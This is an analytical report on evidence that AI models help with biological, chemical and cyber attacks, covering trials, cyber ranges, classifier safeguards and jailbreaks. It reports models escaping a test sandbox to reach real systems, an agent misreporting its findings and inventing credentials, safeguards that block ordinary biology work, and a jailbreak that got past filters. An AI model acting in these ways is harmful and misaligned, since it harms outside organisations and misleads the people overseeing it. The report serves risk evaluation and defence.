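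Jia and colleagues prefer to sort these skills by how long they take to learn. By their estimate, manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions can take years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Such skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and even secondary school students enter competitions to engineer living cells.

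These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how well someone would manage alone, since most of these people had teachers, equipment and colleagues. The claim about the simplest route matters more to the argument, but it is difficult to debate in public because the supporting details could be dangerous.

Hong and colleagues give more weight to the barrier. They suggest that skills such as keeping cultures uncontaminated and judging cell health by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain why participants valued YouTube so highly. They also caution that success at separate tasks does not mean someone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

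The trial contains evidence for both sides. So many people failed at first to measure small volumes accurately that, on the second day, the organisers introduced a lower standard for moving on to later tasks. But more than half of the control group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher or language model. Specialists had expected that task to be hard because students traditionally learn it from a mentor. Individual techniques seem to be a modest barrier that people can overcome with time. The small number of people who completed the core sequence suggests that keeping a long project on course is a larger barrier.

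Models can also already supply some of what people call tacit knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cover laboratory troubleshooting and often rely on tacit knowledge. Models now score far above experts on that test. A model can therefore give a user a good deal of practical judgement in words, but the user still has to recognise when to ask for it and then do the laboratory work.

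### Results for newer models

Most of the public evidence on later models comes from their developers' system cards, which include few controlled trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which the control group had the lowest average score, 0.27 out of 1, and Mythos Preview running as an agent had the highest, 0.68. Participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors. This was fewer than the 6.6 made by those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but still enough that a plan would be unlikely to work unless someone caught them.

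Anthropic relied heavily on expert red-teaming to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Specialists rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant that it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 3 meant that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant that it offered rare insights only a world-leading expert could provide. The median score from the biology experts was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower.

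Science-trained fellows at Anthropic also tried to plan an attack with a novel weapon. The model contributed a lot to the design and helped them discard weak ideas. But reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because the practical details had large gaps. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

VCT scores give a rough picture of progress, although the test has changed slightly over time.

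| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only, 2025 | 5% |
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% |

The latest models are more than twice as accurate as the experts, but their scores have barely changed since April, so the test is no longer much use for judging whether one new model is more dangerous than another. Mythos 5.1 also exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87.

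Refusals complicate comparisons between different companies' models. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. On the questions they answered, the two models scored higher than a newer pre-release model that ranked first on VCT.

### The planning exercises

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the 16-hour crop-protection exercise it had used for Mythos 5, with two teams with plant disease specialists and three with generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, reversing the Mythos 5 result, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

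Anthropic concludes that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Judging by the grades, they probably had, but every team again used the model. The only evidence about how they would have done without it is that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible. The laboratory trial suggests that people are not very good at judging this. Its control group became increasingly sure that models would have helped, while the participants who had models lost confidence in them.

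Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that quotes the model's system card at length, reports that graders estimated the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, against 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said that they could not have finished in the time without the model. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

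A model can therefore save weeks of research even when the resulting plan is poor. It saves time mostly by reviewing literature and analysing data, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 highly capable at both. The same teams found Mythos 5.2 bad at judging which technical details mattered and whether an idea was really new.

### Why Anthropic finds CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic treats both models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make novel ones. It applies CB-1 as a precaution, as it did with Mythos 5. Anthropic had already treated earlier, generally weaker models this way, and Mythos 5.1 did well on the virology tasks.

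The case against CB-2 rests on failures of judgement that recur from one model to the next. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely produced an idea that reviewers thought was new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. It built on whatever approach the user suggested instead of questioning it, and it revised its optimistic plans only when challenged. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported the cited findings.

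As with Mythos 5, novices are the least able to catch such errors. Anthropic's reviewers observed this directly, and it is consistent with the laboratory trial, in which many novices based their work on the wrong materials.

Newer models still make some, but not all, of their predecessors' errors. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, had several of the same weaknesses, and Mythos 5.2 still misjudged novelty and relevance. But the errors in the DNA task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined largely disappeared within about a year. Anthropic also says that better prompting and software around the model reduce some of the failures, but not the shortage of new ideas. Its testers used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which may have had worse weaknesses than the released model, and the company says this modestly lowers its confidence.

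Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how much depends on the opinions of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little compute on an RNA design task and so understated its ability, though it already matched the best people in the field. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not published an independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, as it had for some other risks.

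The CB-2 threshold makes a positive finding difficult. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that tests can measure only substitutes for making a weapon, so a company would need evidence close to the complete process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but only a few convincing weaknesses to show that it has not. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it, and he doubts that Anthropic's methods would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

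SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological risk is more likely to grow gradually than to cross a single clear threshold, because a user must still obtain materials and do physical work. On that view, the system cards show a gradual increase in help to people with some training, with no agreed point at which that help becomes unacceptable.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Neither of the 2026 novice trials included chemistry, so there are no chemical results comparable to Active Site's. Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks were all biological, as was its planning exercise.

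The remaining evidence is expert opinion, and the experts disagree. Of the three chemistry specialists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and about as helpful as Mythos 5. The third called it a very weak assistant and scored it 0. Three ratings are too few to show whether the difference comes from the scenarios, the specialists' own knowledge or their skill with the model. The small chemical planning trial for Mythos 5 does not resolve the disagreement, because it included no novices.

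Biological results are a poor substitute for chemical ones because the two fields require different materials, equipment and practical skills. A model's error rate in one is therefore weak evidence of its error rate in the other. Serious uplift toward chemical weapons is plausible, given the models' extensive knowledge of chemistry, but the public evidence for it is a handful of judgements. The biological evidence is better, and it suggests that models gave novices modest help in 2025 and probably more since, and that they save trained people substantial time.

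Trained people may also be a more pressing concern than novices in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using its models in worrying ways. Trials with novices are a poor guide to how much models help such users, who can already do laboratory work and are better placed to catch a model's mistakes. Individual cases cannot establish uplift either, because nobody knows how far those people would have got without the model.

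## Evidence on cyberattacks

A person who gets a model's advice about a chemical or biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work, but a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because the work happens mostly on computers. The user gives the model a goal and access to a computer. The model runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one, sometimes for hours. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. Its user may therefore need much less skill than the novices in Active Site's laboratory needed.

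A program can also mark many cyber tests, for example by checking whether the model retrieved a secret that testers hid on a practice system. But ExploitGym, a public test built on 869 real software flaws, counts an attack only if it uses the intended flaw, so marking it also requires a judgment about which flaw the attack used. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym for the system card of Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in 2026, each model judged its own attempts.

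Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, since a company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI was speeding up this work. His examples were large technology companies that fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and the Linux kernel project, which had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Almost everyone who writes software needs to look for flaws, whereas fewer people, such as some vaccine researchers, need knowledge of dangerous biology.

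### Advice, single steps and whole operations

A model can explain an unfamiliar program to a hacker who does everything else. It can take over one step, such as searching a large codebase for flaws. Or it can coordinate a whole operation, choosing each step based on the result of the last and recovering when something fails.

As in biology, how much a model's advice helps depends on the user's ability to apply it. Automating one step of an attack saves labour, but the attacker may still get stuck at the next. If a model can coordinate the whole attack, the attacker may have to supply little more than a target, and the number of attacks then depends mainly on money.

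Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs operations entirely by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 in June 2026. In September it saw no indication that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber. The two companies may disagree less than this suggests, because Tier 2 requires a model to develop new offensive methods, and a model can reach Critical without doing so.

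### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report tests of its models' ability to find flaws, write exploits and carry out longer operations. The company switched off its safeguards for these tests.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
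| Crash an up-to-date open-source program without any hint about its flaws | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Write a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 of 410 | 99 of 410 | 132 of 410 |
| Complete a simulated operation with many stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The open-source test covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A crash is the least severe result that counts, and most crashes are far from a usable attack. Mythos 5 reached the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on 13 targets, and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic's cards give two different crash rates for Opus 4.8, 61.5% and 38.5%. These add up to 100%, so the lower figure is probably the rate at which it failed to cause a crash.

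Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them, and Opus 4.8 was even worse at it. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8% of trials but finished an exploit in only 8.8%. The ability to write exploits therefore seems rarer than the ability to find flaws, and it improved the most.

The Firefox figures, including Mythos 5's score of 88.4%, exaggerate the danger to an ordinary user. Testers gave the models known crashes to start from and removed the sandbox, which confines an attack inside the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

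The multi-stage test, developed by the company Irregular, comes closest to measuring coordination. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and include simulated employees of varying alertness and defensive monitoring that responds to the attack. A model can fail by losing track of earlier steps or persisting with a plan that isn't working. Mythos 5 failed more than half the time on the nine scenarios Anthropic used. Anthropic considers the test helpful for judging uplift to novices, although no novices take part in it.

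Newer models have done better. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests in September 2026. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on all of them three weeks later.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in the spring, some sceptics thought it had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Two companies' models had therefore reached the same level within a short time, so Mythos Preview was probably not unique, but the comparison doesn't suggest that it lacked strong cyber capabilities.

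### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, builds simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. A model starts at one point in the network and must move through several machines to reach a set goal, so a range tests a whole operation.

| Range | Network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company with weak security | Mythos 5 solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, Opus 5 in 8 of 10 |
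| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos 5 and Opus 5 never did |
| Doing Life | Like The Last Ones, with some basic defences | No model had solved it when AISI tested Opus 5, which reached step 22 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Company with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

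*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

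The figure of 12 successes in 12 runs comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 74%. Even 74% would be high for a network that the NCSC had helped to review.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than real networks in some ways and harder in others. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff and no AI system responding to the intrusion. AISI had to turn off some standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network was small and had none of the forgotten accounts and outdated equipment that make many real companies easier to attack. AISI also thinks that larger budgets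 or a human guiding the agent could have improved the models' results.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Comparing people with and without a model might not be very informative here, because someone with no skill could have started the successful runs. For a novice, *p*₀, the chance of success without the model, would be close to zero, and *p*₁ would be close to the model's own success rate. An expert team might have broken in without the model, and its uplift would be mostly saved time and wages.

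The result does not yet allow a comparison between companies, because AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. It expects to test other developers' models later. Anthropic had reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

AISI has repeatedly revised its estimates of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*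 (2026).

Models have also broken into real systems during tests, which shows that their ability to do so is not limited to simulations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nobody had set these incidents up as realistic trials, and four victims are too few to estimate a success rate.

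### Reported attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. It estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details.

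Several outside security experts doubted parts of this account. They said Anthropic had released too little technical evidence for other defenders to check, and they questioned how much autonomy the percentage represented. An agent may carry out nine-tenths of the actions while people make most of the important decisions. The critics also pointed out that the attackers had used common tools and had mostly failed. The account is therefore reasonable evidence that a model was automating many steps of real intrusions by late 2025, but weaker evidence that it could run an operation by itself.

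On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally made such software for authorised security testing, but attackers were combining it with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

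The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers used were not new, and said that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It still described the result as an uplift, because the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. The agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It judged that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

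An attacker can benefit greatly from speed and low cost even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a person can try ten targets a month and breaks into 2% of them, while an AI agent tries 1,000 and breaks into 1%. On average, the person succeeds once every five months and the agent succeeds ten times a month. A study that measured only success per attempt would report negative uplift, because the agent's rate is half the person's.

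On 5 December the FBI similarly warned that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The bureau did not name the victims or the people responsible, and it announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

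The FBI says that ARTEX, a free security-testing tool of the kind the NCSC had described, shows a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026). A short news summary, ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The agents have automated many steps but only some of the coordination.

### A rise in attacks and its causes

These warnings show that attackers use models, but not how many attacks would have happened without them. Neither agency has published a count of incidents or an estimate of how many attackers would have succeeded with older tools.

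On 3 November, NCSC officials said that vendors were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks will rise if criminals who already broke into companies switch to AI tools, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

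Detection could also skew the evidence, because noisy attacks are easier to notice and defenders who have just received a list of warning signs will recognise more of them. The public may also see attacks where there were none. Skinner mentions widespread technology outages in the United States in the weeks before the FBI's warning, most of which officials attributed to technical faults.

Even the spread of a tool is hard to interpret. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, about three months after its release. ThreatRoundup reported a count of 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the removal, so taking down the original copy did little to stop the tool from spreading. The figure is not a count of attackers, because some installations belonged to researchers and security testers.

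The case that models cause some additional attacks is nevertheless strong. The mechanism is plain, AISI has found that a capable agent costs little, and investigators have linked particular incidents to AI tools. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate at a larger scale, but it did not expect their goals to change much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Nobody has publicly shown how large the effect is. Even so, the evidence for serious uplift is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and much stronger than for chemical ones.

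### What there would be to remove

The proposal to remove dangerous knowledge also requires that much of the uplift come from knowledge the model holds. Cyberattacks don't fit that requirement well. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and thinks its skill at them probably came from general improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also increasingly sees cyber ability as a by-product of progress in areas such as programming and working independently.

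Facts about particular flaws are the easiest cyber knowledge to identify, but deleting them would achieve little, because users can supply them. In Anthropic's Chrome test, for example, the model is given the flawed program and the official fix, and has to work out an exploit from them. Such facts also become less useful as people update their software, while the biology of a dangerous virus stays useful to an attacker for decades. Flaws that nobody has discovered yet cannot be in the training data.

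Broader technical knowledge is a more plausible target for removal. The models that solved Zero Energy drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols, and they would probably have done worse without it. But network administrators need the same knowledge, and so do programmers, who are among the models' main customers. An agent with internet access could also look up the missing knowledge in documentation. Even if the extra reading made a run ten times as expensive, the run would cost only about $1,700.

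Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 produced far more working exploits. Exploit writing may depend on something specific that a developer could suppress in a model without making it worse at finding flaws for defenders. Or exploits may just be harder programming problems, which models solve more often as they get better at programming. Successful Firefox trials rose from 22 out of 250 with Opus 4.8 to 131 out of 250 with Opus 5, without deliberate cyber training, which favours the second explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because any large collection of text and code contains a good deal about security.

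Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It blocks the same kind of search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source. A filter can apply this rule, which is based on who is likely to be asking, by checking each request. Deleting the model's underlying skill at finding flaws would deprive both defenders and attackers of it.

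Developers would also have to remove dangerous knowledge from the models that attackers use. The attackers the NCSC described favoured cheap open-weight models, so the makers of those models would have to adopt the method themselves. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months, and later tests found smaller gaps. Those tests came before the jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap may have widened again.

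The proposal to remove dangerous knowledge is easier to apply to biology than to cyberattacks. Some knowledge about pathogens has few ordinary uses, so a developer could at least try to separate it from the rest. To prevent cyberattacks, a developer would have to remove part of a model's ability to understand how a program fails, which programmers also need in order to repair it.

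## Filters on what a model reads and writes

The case for removing dangerous knowledge depends partly on the claim that developers cannot rely on filters. Claude Fable, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had put on any model, is probably the best public test of this.

### How Claude Fable's filters work

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so the main difference for a user is the filters. An exchange with Fable goes through these steps:

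1. Classifiers check the user's request for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable answers, and the classifiers check the text it produces.
3. If a classifier fires, it blocks Fable and a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
4. A notice tells the user that the other model is answering.

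Developers building on Fable can have it refuse flagged requests instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch.

Anthropic uses a written set of rules, called a constitution, to define which content is allowed and which is blocked. Researchers use the rules to produce example conversations of both kinds, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores each new exchange, and Anthropic sets the score at which an exchange is blocked. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones.

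The fallback limits what someone can gain by asking Fable a forbidden question, because the answer comes from a model that the public can already use. Anthropic found that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. This is a large reduction, since Mythos 5 completed about ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. But a fallback offers less protection as the weaker model improves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, so a model as capable as Opus 5.5 needs its own filters.

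Filters also let Anthropic give different users different levels of access to the same model. It first gave Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software. By November 2026, security teams could apply for access to the Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The biology program is designed to loosen the limits on biology for approved applicants while keeping the other safeguards on. Filters make this possible without a separate version of the model with the dangerous knowledge removed, which Li and colleagues had proposed.

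At the same time, Anthropic announced a less visible safeguard for some requests about developing AI. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that Fable would not fall back to another model in these cases and that users would not see the intervention. The safeguard would instead make Fable less effective, using methods such as altering prompts or steering the model's activations. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker less information about what triggered it, but an innocent user can't tell that the answer is worse than it should be, and so has no reason to complain.

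### The June jailbreak and the export controls

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests, and had not found any. Another outside group tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none of them. However, the UK's AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make finding them take so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

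The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to block foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

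Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government let Mythos 5 return first, to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the administration "a fragile truce".

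Fable returned with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to recognise, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported. The episode fits Amodei's complaint that a developer learns of a weakness in its filters only when somebody finds it. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

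The jailbreak may nevertheless have given attackers very little. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak provided almost no uplift, because anyone could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it on the other models. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

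Anthropic explains the result by what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable than for earlier models. Minor jailbreaks are then less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the harmless material near the boundary, but a wide margin also blocks ordinary work that falls inside it.

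The company has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, which is essentially uplift, although it led to two models being taken offline for more than two weeks.

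Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this on difficult science questions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that had beaten earlier filters. An attacker may therefore get a worse answer than the model could otherwise give. Cunningham and colleagues see this as limited protection, because the two jailbreaks reduced accuracy by such different amounts that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less.

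### Why most alarms are false

Because dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can be wrong about nearly every exchange it flags. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter would flag 99 dangerous exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
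|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,099 | about 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 flagged exchanges are dangerous, or about 1%. In general, if *π* is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

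Even if the filter caught all 100 dangerous exchanges, still only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more dangerous exchanges. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.1%, about 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 100,000.

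These numbers are invented, but real filters have the same problem. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter that Cunningham and colleagues built for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of queries, or 5,000 in every 10 million. If 100 of those 10 million were dangerous and the filter caught every one, 98% of its flags would still be false alarms.

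A company that closed an account or called the police after every flag would act against about 100 innocent people for every guilty one. A fallback to a weaker model is a sensible response because it does much less harm to innocent users, so the company can set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, so the true chance could be higher. But the same person would also set off about 99 alarms, and that many from one account are very good evidence of an attack, even though a single alarm is poor evidence. Anthropic decided to keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days partly so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.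 This reduces privacy for customers who want nobody to store their conversations. Anthropic later designed a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure.

### The cost to biologists and security staff

False alarms are concentrated among users such as virologists and security testers, who ask about viruses or software exploits all day, while most people never do. A filter that interrupts less than 5% of sessions on average can therefore interrupt nearly every session for some users.

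At launch, Fable sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, because waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months. Users complained that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model still refused to explain human reproduction.

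In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary under the new rules. People can now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and school-level biology with far fewer interruptions.

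The change helped professional biologists much less. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gives two examples of why legitimate and dangerous requests are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. In such cases a sincere request and a malicious one may be identical, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

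Vetted access deals with this by checking the person instead of the request, but it has been slow to reach scientists. When Anthropic expanded its support for researchers, those in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models, and the company had only just enrolled the first participants in the access scheme it was building with the US government. At the September launch of Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't eliminate it, because an approved user could have bad intentions or lose control of an account.

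Security staff have the same difficulty, and delay may hurt them more because attackers are using AI against them now. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that giving defenders the strongest model early lets them fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A defender waiting for approval gets little of that head start. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting every user search for software flaws. *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of Anthropic's programming tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Requests to write exploits, search compiled programs for flaws, or do penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems, still go to an Opus model.

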